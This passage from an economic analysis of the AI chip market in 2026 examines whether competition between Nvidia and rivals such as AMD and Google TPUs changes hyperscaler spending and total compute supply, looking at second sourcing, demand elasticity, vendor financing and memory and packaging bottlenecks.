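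None of the published accounts of these delays describes a buyer replacing late Nvidia equipment with another company's chips. The closest case is OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs when it was short of compute, but the reports don't connect that plan with a late Nvidia delivery. A buyer might switch without announcing it, since neither company would gain much from publicity.

There is better evidence of buyers turning from other suppliers to Nvidia. Google reportedly turned to Nvidia when it ran short of TPUs, Anthropic added SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs to its capacity from Google and Amazon, and Microsoft kept relying mainly on Nvidia when its own Maia 200 chip was late. Nvidia is the easiest supplier to turn to because customers' software usually runs on its chips already and many cloud companies rent them out. So far, customers of Nvidia's rivals seem to have used Nvidia as a second source more often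 than Nvidia's customers have used those rivals.

### How the first supplier responds

A buyer's decision to keep another supplier available can change what the first supplier charges and how much capacity it builds. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information*, from the operations journal M&SOM, models this choice. A manufacturer needs a special component now and will need more later, but doesn't know how much. It can promise all its business to one supplier or keep the right to use a newcomer later. The suppliers know their own costs, but the buyer doesn't. The suppliers must pay for production capacity before they can deliver.

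A buyer that keeps the option of switching to a second chip supplier may save money later if the newcomer turns out to be cheaper. But the first supplier then expects to earn less in later years, so it asks for more at the start. Suppose a supplier needs $20,000 in profit from a customer over two generations of chips. If it expects $15,000 from the second generation, it can accept $5,000 on the first. If competition will cut the second-generation profit to $5,000, it needs $15,000 on the first. The buyer has to weigh the higher starting price against what it hopes to save later.

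Which choice is better depends on the cost of capacity:

- If capacity is cheap, the newcomer can build enough to replace the first supplier entirely. The option to switch is then very valuable, so the buyer should keep it.
- If capacity is expensive, the newcomer builds only enough to meet demand that the first supplier can't. The first supplier loses little business and doesn't need to raise its starting price much, so the option is again worth keeping.
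- If the cost is somewhere in between, the higher starting price outweighs the benefit, and the buyer does better with one supplier.

The result for expensive capacity holds only if demand may grow and the newcomer's own costs are fairly low. Higher or less predictable demand makes a second source more attractive.

In the model, the first supplier may build more capacity if it expects to lose business to a rival. A supplier with a lot of capacity is harder to replace, so it has less to fear from the newcomer and less reason to charge more at the start. As a result, second sourcing can lead to too much initial capacity. If something similar happened with AI chips, the threat of TPUs could increase the supply of compute by making Nvidia reserve more production, even if Google sold no extra chips.

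The AI chip market in 2026 looks most like the case where capacity is expensive. Nvidia is sold out, so a buyer who also orders from AMD or Google gets chips that Nvidia could not have supplied. Nvidia's high margin also fits this case, because a rival that serves only the demand Nvidia cannot meet puts little pressure on Nvidia's prices.

The model differs from the AI chip market in two ways, however. It has one buyer, whereas Nvidia can sell chips that one customer turns down to the next in the queue. More importantly, each supplier in the model builds its own capacity, but Nvidia and its main rivals depend on TSMC and the same memory makers. If Nvidia responds to competition by reserving more packaging and memory, total supply grows only if TSMC and the memory makers expand. Otherwise, less packaging and memory is left for Nvidia's rivals, and the buyer's second source has fewer chips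 to offer.

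## Whether supplier competition raises total spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. A second chip supplier could raise or lower that total, because cheaper chips reduce the cost of each data centre but also make more data centres worth building.

Fitzgerald tracks the four companies' results and forecasts:

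| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
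| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's total includes its warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the quarter's spending.

The companies have so far given only general guidance for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together that year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscaler spending at $416 billion in 2025. It lists analysts' average forecasts as $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Those analysts expect almost no growth from 2027 to 2030, but their record is poor. The Next Web (2026) reports that the average forecast for 2026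 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

### Why cheaper compute can mean less spending

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut leads buyers to take just enough extra to keep their spending the same. If e is the elasticity and c is the new cost of compute as a fraction of the old cost, then, relative to their old levels:

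compute bought = c^(–e)

spending = c × c^(–e) = c^(1 – e)

In the earlier example, a fall in chip suppliers' gross margin from 75% to 60% cut the cost of compute by 19%, so c is 0.81. The last column applies the result to $730 billion, the middle of the current forecast, as if all of it were for AI.

| Elasticity | Compute bought | Spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | –19% | –$139 billion |
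| 0.5 | +11% | –10% | –$73 billion |
| 1 | +23% | no change | none |
| 1.2 | +29% | +4% | +$31 billion |
| 1.5 | +37% | +11% | +$81 billion |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the companies spend 10% less but get 11% more compute. A fall in capital spending after a price war among chip suppliers would therefore not necessarily mean that compute was growing more slowly.

The formula assumes that buyers can get the extra chips, which they often couldn't in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. If the number of chips is fixed, a 19% fall in the cost of compute cuts spending by 19%, whatever the elasticity. But a rival that supplies chips nobody would otherwise have made will raise spending. At unchanged prices, 5% more chips means about 5% more spending.

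Costs have been rising because memory has become more expensive. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% increase in the cost of compute would raise spending by about 5%. Some of the increase in the companies' spending forecasts since January may therefore be for more expensive parts rather than more computing.

### Measured elasticities

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of demand for AI compute as a whole. The closest studies look at demand for ordinary cloud computing and for the tokens AI companies sell.

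*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper about cryptocurrency mining, collects estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cloud computing. A study of Amazon's cloud in 2013 found an elasticity of 1.2. More recent studies found lower values. One found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented servers, and another found about 0.5. These lower values suggest that a price cut would now reduce spending on cloud computing, although renting a server for a website is very different from training a model.

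*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how token use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so the paper can compare hosts without differences in model quality distorting the result. When a host's price fell by 1% relative to the others, its token volume rose by about 1.1%.

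That figure is too high for the whole market, because some of those tokens came from developers switching hosts, which doesn't add to total demand. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that in the short run a price cut probably doesn't raise total spending on tokens. They leave open whether it does over several years, since companies take time to find uses for AI.

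*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, grouped models by company and quality tier and estimated a price elasticity of 0.78. Lisk had to assume a size for the whole market because OpenRouter's data don't show how much business goes elsewhere. Assuming a smaller market raised the estimate to 1.10. The first estimate implies that a price cut lowers spending, while the second implies that it raises spending.

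A recent sale produced much larger responses. OpenAI and OpenRouter discounted two new models, Terra and Luna, for about three weeks from late July 2026. For most of that time, Terra was 60% cheaper than at launch and Luna 90% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. At those prices, spending more than doubled on Terra and rose about 40% on Luna.

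But this is weak evidence about total demand. About three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other AI companies. Both models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. When OpenRouter's part of the discount ended, their prices roughly doubled, but daily use over the next six days averaged 38% higher than during the sale, so something other than price was driving much of the growth.

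Even a correct elasticity for tokens would overstate the elasticity for compute, because compute is only part of what a token costs. Suppose compute makes up 60% of the token price. A 19% fall in the cost of compute then lowers the token price by about 11%, and at an elasticity of 1.1, customers use about 14% more tokens. But the compute for each token costs 19% less, so total spending on compute falls by 7% or 8%.

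Over a longer period, customers may start using AI in more demanding ways as it gets cheaper. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that coding agents used about 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality of model fell. The study could not separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models, which people trust with bigger jobs.

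Some large customers cut back during part of the same period. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the payments company Ramp on what American businesses pay for AI. The average price per million tokens fell 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to 68 cents, partly because customers moved to cheaper models. In August, the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. That is only one month, but these companies account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue.

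Most of these elasticity estimates fall between 0.5 and 1.2. Over that range, a 19% fall in the cost of compute would change spending by between –10% and +4%. The elasticity for AI could be higher, since none of the studies covers training or research, which use most of Anthropic's compute. An AI lab that is racing its competitors may spend all the money it can raise, whatever compute costs. In that case, its spending depends more on how much it can raise than on the elasticity.

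### Spending has caught up with cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026 the cash capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

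*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. They have cut share buybacks by 83% to save cash.

A company that can't raise enough money for all the chips it wants may spend the same amount when chips get cheaper and buy more of them. Suppose a company wants 2 million H100-equivalents at $38,000 each, which would cost $76 billion, but can raise only $57 billion. It buys 1.5 million. If the cost per unit then falls by 19% to $30,780, the full plan costs $61.6 billion, which is still more than the company can raise. It spends the same $57 billion and gets 1.85 million units, or 23% more.

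A company that could raise more money, say $70 billion, would spend less after the price cut. It would have bought 1.84 million units at the old price, but at the new price it can buy all 2 million for $61.6 billion, a saving of $8.4 billion. The price cut does not increase spending in either case, because the company already wanted more compute than it could afford. Spending would rise only if cheaper chips led the company to want a larger data centre, or led investors to give it more money.

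Google's parent, Alphabet, is closer to this limit than Microsoft. Its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by about $9 billion in the third quarter, and Ehsan reports that it raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt. Its shares fell almost 13% after it published the results, though Chittum notes that slower growth in search advertising also worried investors. Microsoft's operating cash flow still exceeded its cash capital spending by $18.6 billion. A company that is selling shares to pay for data centres could use savings on chips to sell fewer shares.

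Companies this profitable can spend past that limit. Amazon's free cash flow was also negative, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." An August analysis of Anthropic, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. AI labs and small cloud companies depend much more on outside money than the hyperscalers do, so chip suppliers can also compete for their orders by helping to finance them.

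### AMD pays in shares

AMD has offered two of its largest customers a stake in the company. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each.
- The first batch becomes available after AMD delivers one gigawatt of MI450 chips, and the last only after OpenAI or its partners have bought six gigawatts.
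- AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last batch.
- OpenAI has a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt.
- The warrant expires in October 2030.

Meta signed a similar agreement in February 2026. AMD (2026) describes a plan to supply up to six gigawatts of chips, with another warrant for up to 160 million shares. Meta also must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant. Fortune (2026) reports the same price of one cent a share, a chip deal worth up to $100 billion, and a possible stake of about 10% of AMD.

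In effect, the warrants are a rebate that grows with the customer's purchases. For example, if OpenAI received a sixth of its shares for the first gigawatt and each share was worth $200, they would total about $5.3 billion, or a fifth of the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of servers and networking. At $600 a share, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, or more than 60% of the estimated cost of six gigawatts.

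AMD's other shareholders pay for this by owning a smaller share of the company. AMD's filing describes OpenAI's warrant as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement. A buyer with an equally good offer from Nvidia would need such an inducement to take on the work of moving its software.

The warrants give OpenAI and Meta a reason to buy more from AMD, but not necessarily to spend more in total, since either company could reduce its Nvidia orders by the same amount. OpenAI's warrant also can't help fund the first gigawatt, because OpenAI receives no shares until it has paid for that gigawatt or found a partner to pay for it. It could then sell the shares and put the money towards the next gigawatt.

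### Nvidia lends its credit

Nvidia can help its customers earlier because it has far more cash than AMD. Nvidia earned a net profit of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, while AMD had total revenue of $11.5 billion in roughly the same quarter (AMD, 2026).

By November 2025, Nvidia had announced plans to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and an agreement for Anthropic to run its models on Nvidia hardware for the first time. A lab can immediately spend its share of Nvidia's nearly $50 billion of investments on chips, buildings or salaries, so the money is much more useful than a warrant if the lab is short of funds.

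By August 2026, Nvidia's credit support for its customers included up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If the $118 billion in guarantees that Eastmoney reported in November includes that commitment, the Ohio campus accounts for almost 90% of the total.

Such a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing. Suppose a small cloud company needs to borrow $10 billion for Nvidia servers, and banks want 9% interest because they doubt that it will keep its tenants. If Nvidia promises to cover missed payments, the banks might accept 6%. The company then saves $300 million a year, or $1.5 billion over five years if it repays no principal before then. That is worth about as much to the company as a 15% discount on the servers, but Nvidia still receives the full price. If the banks would otherwise have refused the loan, the guarantee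 gains Nvidia an additional sale.

This kind of help is more likely to raise total spending than a price cut of similar value, because it goes to companies that want more compute than they can pay for. A guarantee for Microsoft would add little, since banks will lend to it anyway. It is harder to say how much of the financing is a response to competition, because Nvidia would have some reason to help weak borrowers even if it had no rivals.

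### Lucent's loans to telephone companies

Telecom equipment makers used the same method in the late 1990s, when hundreds of new companies were building telephone and internet networks in the United States. Many had little revenue, so the suppliers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American supplier, competed for these orders with Nortel and Cisco, which also financed their customers, so a supplier that refused to lend risked losing the sale.

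By September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its annual revenue. One of the best-known borrowers was Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by radio. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. When investors stopped funding new telecom companies, Winstar could not survive without more loans. Lucent refused, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million.

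Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that year for customers who might not pay. It lost more from equipment it could no longer sell. Excluding the businesses it spun off, its revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $8.5 billion in 2003. Supplier loans had let customers build earlier and faster than their income justified, so part of the extra spending disappeared when the loans stopped.

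Relative to sales, Nvidia's guarantees are about as large as Lucent's commitments were. The $118 billion is 28% of the $424 billion in revenue Nvidia expects this year. But it equals only about two quarters of Nvidia's profit, whereas Lucent's commitments equaled more than six years of profit at its 2000 level. Nvidia has been borrowing more. Its August balance sheet, reproduced by OpenCapital, shows long-term debt of $32.4 billion, up from $7.5 billion at the previous year-end. It also shows total assets of $320 billion and liabilities of $91 billion.

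Nvidia could therefore survive losses that would have ruined Lucent, but its customers' spending is more vulnerable. While compute is scarce, another tenant would quickly take over a failed customer's data centre, and the guarantee would cost Nvidia little. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling. It would probably stop offering new ones, and the companies that depended on them would have to stop building.

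### Google and Microsoft

Google relies mainly on its own chips and Microsoft mainly on Nvidia's, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what an alternative supplier is worth. Each company spent about $175 billion in cash on capital investment from 2023 to 2025, according to its published accounts. With finance leases included, Microsoft's total rises to about $235 billion.

| | Google | Microsoft |
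|---|---|---|
| Cash capital spending, 2023–2025 | $176 billion | $174 billion |
| Microsoft's spending including finance leases | – | $235 billion |
| AI compute owned at the end of 2025 | about 5 million H100-equivalents | just under 3.5 million |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million of cash spending | 28 | 20 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million, including Microsoft's leases | – | 15 |

Google therefore got 40% to 90% more compute per dollar. The price of its chips could explain much of this. TPUs provided about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's prices for late 2025, each H100-equivalent of TPU compute cost about $12,000 less than the same compute from Nvidia chips, so buying those 4 million from Nvidia would have cost about $48 billion more. Adding that to Google's spending would lower its compute from 28 H100-equivalents per $1 million to about 22, close to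 Microsoft's 20.

The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the chip, because the two companies differ in too many other ways. Capital spending includes ordinary servers, offices, and buildings that won't hold AI chips until later, and the accounts don't list these separately. Google pays its chip designers out of its research budget, so their salaries don't appear in its capital spending. Epoch AI's compute figures leave out Microsoft's Maia chips and are only a rough guide to useful work. Microsoft also rents some capacity from other cloud companies, so the compute it owns may be a poor guide to the compute it uses.

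Spending growth also doesn't clearly show whether cheaper chips encourage a company to build more. Google's capital spending rose 114% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 30% for Microsoft, but Google reports cash spending and Microsoft's figure includes finance leases. Microsoft's cash spending more than doubled over the same period, so most of the difference disappears when both companies use the same measure. Google Cloud's revenue was also growing about twice as fast as Azure's, which gave Google another reason to expand.

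Google's growing TPU sales add a further complication, because Google counts TPU systems it intends to sell as inventory, not capital spending. When another company buys them, they count as that company's capital spending, even though Google invested in the chip.

A company that gains a new supplier partway through the year might provide a better test. Meta signed its agreement with AMD in February 2026, a few weeks after it first forecast its spending for the year. By October, the midpoint of Meta's forecast had risen 12%, from $125 billion to $140 billion, similar to the increases of 11% for Google and 10% for Amazon. But AMD was due to start shipping Meta's first gigawatt of chips only in the second half of the year, so any effect on Meta's total spending is more likely to appear in 2027.

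## Memory, packaging and power limits that all chip suppliers share

AMD depends on the same suppliers as Nvidia to make Meta's chips. TSMC makes the processors and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). However many companies design chips, the number that reach data centres depends on how much these four suppliers can produce and whether there is enough power to run the chips.

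Each chip needs some of every input, so the input that runs out first sets the total:

chips in service = the smallest value of (amount of an input available ÷ amount needed per chip)

Suppose the world has enough advanced wafers for 30 million chips in a year, enough packaging for 12 million, enough power for 11 million and enough memory for 10 million. Memory limits the industry to 10 million chips, so more packaging would add nothing. If memory makers expand enough to supply 13 million chips, output rises only to 11 million, because power becomes the limit.

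### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many chips each company made. Epoch AI starts from its sales figures and moves them back in time, by about ten weeks for processors and eight weeks for packaging and memory. It then adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, such as roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H200s at the end of 2025.
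2. Multiply by the components in each chip, with an allowance for waste. When packaging fails, the processor and memory are lost too.
3. Divide by world supply. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by an estimated price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer and adds about a tenth for other foundries. For packaging, it uses analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity. For memory, it divides a manufacturer's HBM revenue by that manufacturer's market share.

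| Input | Four designers, 2024 | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | – | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced wafers | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

The annual memory figures are fairly solid. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The other figures have changed more. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the four companies' share at over 90% of packaging and 12% of advanced wafers.

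The quarterly figures depend heavily on assumptions about inventory. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026 but did not disclose what they were. Epoch AI attributes about three quarters of this to GPUs and assumes that HBM made up half of the GPU portion, with a plausible range of 30% to 70%. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the four companies' combined share of HBM in the last quarter of 2025 by about seven percentage points. Epoch AI also has no inventory figures for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their memory use.

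### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest input in the fourth quarter of 2024, when the four companies used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They used 99% in the next quarter. TSMC expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 during 2025, and the four companies' share fell to around 85%.

Memory became scarce as packaging became easier to get. The four companies' share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% a quarter later and 97% by the end of 2025. One reason was that newer chips carry much more memory, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 80 on the H100. The other was that American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had been stockpiling HBM, and left more for US companies. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market only doubled.

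Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to go in them. This is better evidence that HBM is scarce than AI chip designers' high share of purchases. Hardly anyone else buys HBM, so their share would be high even if the factories had spare capacity.

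Wafers were a softer limit because AI companies could outbid other customers. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, the most advanced that TSMC made in volume in 2025, than all four AI chip designers together. Wafers made up only about 13% of what the four companies spent on components in 2025. If components are a quarter of a chip's selling price, doubling the price of wafers would add just over 3% to the price of the chip. A phone maker would find it much harder to absorb doubled wafer prices. Competition for these wafers will get tougher, though, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, unlike its Blackwell chips.

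### What limits supply in late 2026

Epoch AI's component data stop at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Nvidia's behaviour since then fits that forecast. Most of the increase in its supply contracts in the quarter to July was for memory, and the company told investors in August that memory prices would rise further in 2027.

The argument that power is the main limit relies partly on older statements. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was short of powered buildings and might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. But according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's investor call that month, the GPUs already installed were fully used. The summary lists power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as constraints.

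Memory is sold out and its price is still rising, so it is probably what limits world output in late 2026. If buyers across the industry had more chips than they could plug in, many would postpone orders, and memory makers would have trouble selling everything they made. We can't tell from high GPU rents which input is scarcest, because a rented GPU comes with a building and a power supply, and a shortage of either chips or power would raise its rent. Power is still the first limit at many individual sites, including those waiting years for a grid connection.

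Power could become the main limit fairly soon. Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth implies revenue of roughly $740 billion in the year to January 2028. If data centres still provide 92% of revenue, as they did recently, and Nvidia earns $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, its customers will need about 17 gigawatts of new capacity for that year's chips. That is about four times the 4.25 gigawatts Nvidia has helped to secure for OpenAI at the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, where the first data centres should be ready in the year to January 2029. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* calls securing land, power and buildings "the next critical phase" of the build-out.

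Where power is short, a second chip supplier adds compute only if its chips do more work per watt than Nvidia's or can go into buildings that Nvidia's can't. Amazon, for example, cools its Trainium2 servers with air, so it can install them in data halls that have no liquid cooling.

### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold in a year:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Compared with that quarter's revenue |
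|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | 0.9 times |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | 1.4 times |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | 1.5 times |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | 2.9 times |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | 3.4 times |

The first two totals are from Fortune (2026) and the next two are from NVIDIA. The latest is from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), which puts Nvidia's commitments at $540 billion, including those to customers.

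The $160 billion increase in Nvidia's supply commitments in the quarter to July was mainly for memory, largely under long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. Worldwide HBM sales in 2025 were about $35 billion. The contracts cover several years, memory prices have risen since 2025, and some of the money may be for ordinary memory, so Nvidia hasn't necessarily bought more than four times as much HBM as the world made that year. It has still reserved a great deal of what the three manufacturers can sell.

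Most of these purchases are for the near future. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year, $88 billion in the year after that and only $12 billion later. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said that the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Unless the contracts signed since July are very different, the amounts for the last years of the decade are small.

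### How buying ahead can shut rivals out

A company can hurt its competitors by buying up something they need. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Competitors can still make their products, but they have to pay more for the scarce input or use less of it. The strategy can be profitable even if it raises the leading company's own costs, as long as it also keeps the price of the final product high.

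For example, suppose Nvidia sells a million chips a year, and a rival wants memory for 100,000. The rival would earn $20,000 on each chip before paying for the memory, so it will bid up to $2 billion. If the rival's chips would force Nvidia to cut its own price by $3,000, Nvidia would lose $3 billion. Nvidia should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 billion for the same supply, even if it leaves the memory unused.

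What happens to total compute depends on what Nvidia does with the memory:

- If it leaves the memory unused, the world gets 100,000 fewer chips.
- If it makes chips of its own, the world gets about as many as before, but buyers have less choice and Nvidia faces less pressure on its price.
- If its order leads the memory maker to build a new production line, there can be enough for both companies.

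A shortage like the one in October 2026 is a bad time for the warehouse strategy. Nvidia already seems to charge less than its customers would pay, so another 100,000 chips from a rival might not lower its price at all. In that case, the $3 billion reason to exclude the rival would disappear, and Nvidia would want the memory only to sell more chips. Excluding rivals could still benefit Nvidia later, because a customer that can't get enough AMD chips in 2027 has little reason to move its software to them, which will leave AMD a weaker competitor when the shortage ends.

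Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. Citing SemiAnalysis, the article says Nvidia's commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's own figures show smaller increases of $160 billion in the quarter to July and $111 billion in the next.

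There is little sign that Nvidia is buying parts just to keep them from others. Its inventory grew 22% in the quarter to July, from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion, while its production costs grew 18%. It was also preparing to launch Vera Rubin, which would explain some of the extra stock. It had not reserved more supplies than it was likely to need. In July it had committed to $87 billion of supplies for the year to January 2028. That is less than half of the roughly $200 billion it would spend on production that year if revenue were $740 billion and gross margin were 72.5%.

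Nvidia's rivals are also committing to purchases in advance. Alphabet's purchase commitments of $924.4 billion in September were more than twice Nvidia's, although they include electricity and video rights. Google can therefore protect its memory supply much better than a start-up can. AMD has less money, but it expects customers for about three gigawatts of chips in 2027, and it could hardly plan on that scale without reserving parts.

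Even if Nvidia only wants to meet its own demand, its purchases hurt smaller rivals. A memory maker that has sold most of its output through 2028 has little left for a company that launches a good new chip in 2027. Established alternatives to Nvidia may survive the shortage, while newer ones that might have competed with them may never reach volume production.

### Orders that pay for new factories

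Nvidia's contracts can also increase supply, because some of them pay for new production lines. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes deals with six suppliers to expand capacity through 2028. In November Nvidia announced more. Among the projects are these:

- Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, plans to expand its production of substrates for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Substrates are the small circuit boards under the chips. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full expansion is due in the third quarter of 2028, according to NVIDIA (2026).
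- Amkor is expanding advanced packaging in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion, part of which Nvidia will pay in advance.
- SPIL, another Taiwanese company, is adding packaging lines with several billion dollars from Nvidia. They are due by mid-2029.
- Nvidia's suppliers plan to double their capacity for testing chips between 2026 and 2027.

Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) notes that the new SPIL lines, like those at Kinsus, will be dedicated to Nvidia. AMD can't use them, but it may still benefit if Nvidia moves work there from factories that both companies use, because that would leave room for AMD's orders.

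The main weakness of these projects as a source of extra compute is that they expand packaging and substrate production when the binding constraint is memory. The new packaging lines and substrate factories won't increase chip output until there is enough memory for the additional chips.

It is less clear how much new capacity Nvidia's memory contracts will create. Memory makers have reason to be cautious about building, since a plant takes years to finish and prices can collapse before it opens, as they did in 2023. A customer that promises to buy for three years takes over part of that risk. But with prices this high, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have expanded anyway, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much of its $160 billion depends on new production lines. Some of these contracts must be reserving memory for Nvidia that the manufacturers were already going to make.

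A second large chip designer could encourage memory makers to add capacity. Nvidia took 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, so a memory maker that builds a new plant has to worry about what Nvidia will pay once the plant is finished. This is another case of the hold-up problem. If Google and AMD also want large amounts of HBM, the memory maker can sell to them instead, which makes building less risky. The argument makes sense in theory, but there are no good estimates of how much memory capacity competition among buyers has added.

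### When a second supplier adds compute

A rival's chips add to the world's compute if they get more computing out of each unit of the scarce input, or if the rival's orders lead to new capacity. The 2025 figures allow a rough test of the first possibility. The table's compute shares are for the third quarter and correct for Epoch AI's overestimate of Trainium2 numbers.

| Designer | Share of compute sold, third quarter of 2025 | Share of HBM, 2025 | Share of CoWoS packaging, 2025 |
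|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | 69% | 59% |
| Google | 21% | 8% | 13% |
| Amazon | 6% | 6% | about 7% |
| AMD | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The memory and compute figures don't cover exactly the same period. Most of the memory in chips sold in the third quarter went into them during the second, and Nvidia's share of HBM was rising throughout the year. But this mismatch is too small to explain the difference for Google, which produced 21% of the compute with 8% of the memory. If Nvidia had used that memory at its average efficiency, it would have produced only about 7% of the compute, and the world total would have been about 14% lower.

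That looks like strong evidence that Google's chips added compute, but H100-equivalents ignore memory, and published specifications show how much this matters:

| Chip | Memory | H100-equivalents | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 0.93 | 34 GB |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 2.3 | 82 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 2.5 | 77 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2.5 | 115 GB |
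| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2.5 | 114 GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 0.66 | 146 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 8.8 | 33 GB |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 10 | 43 GB |

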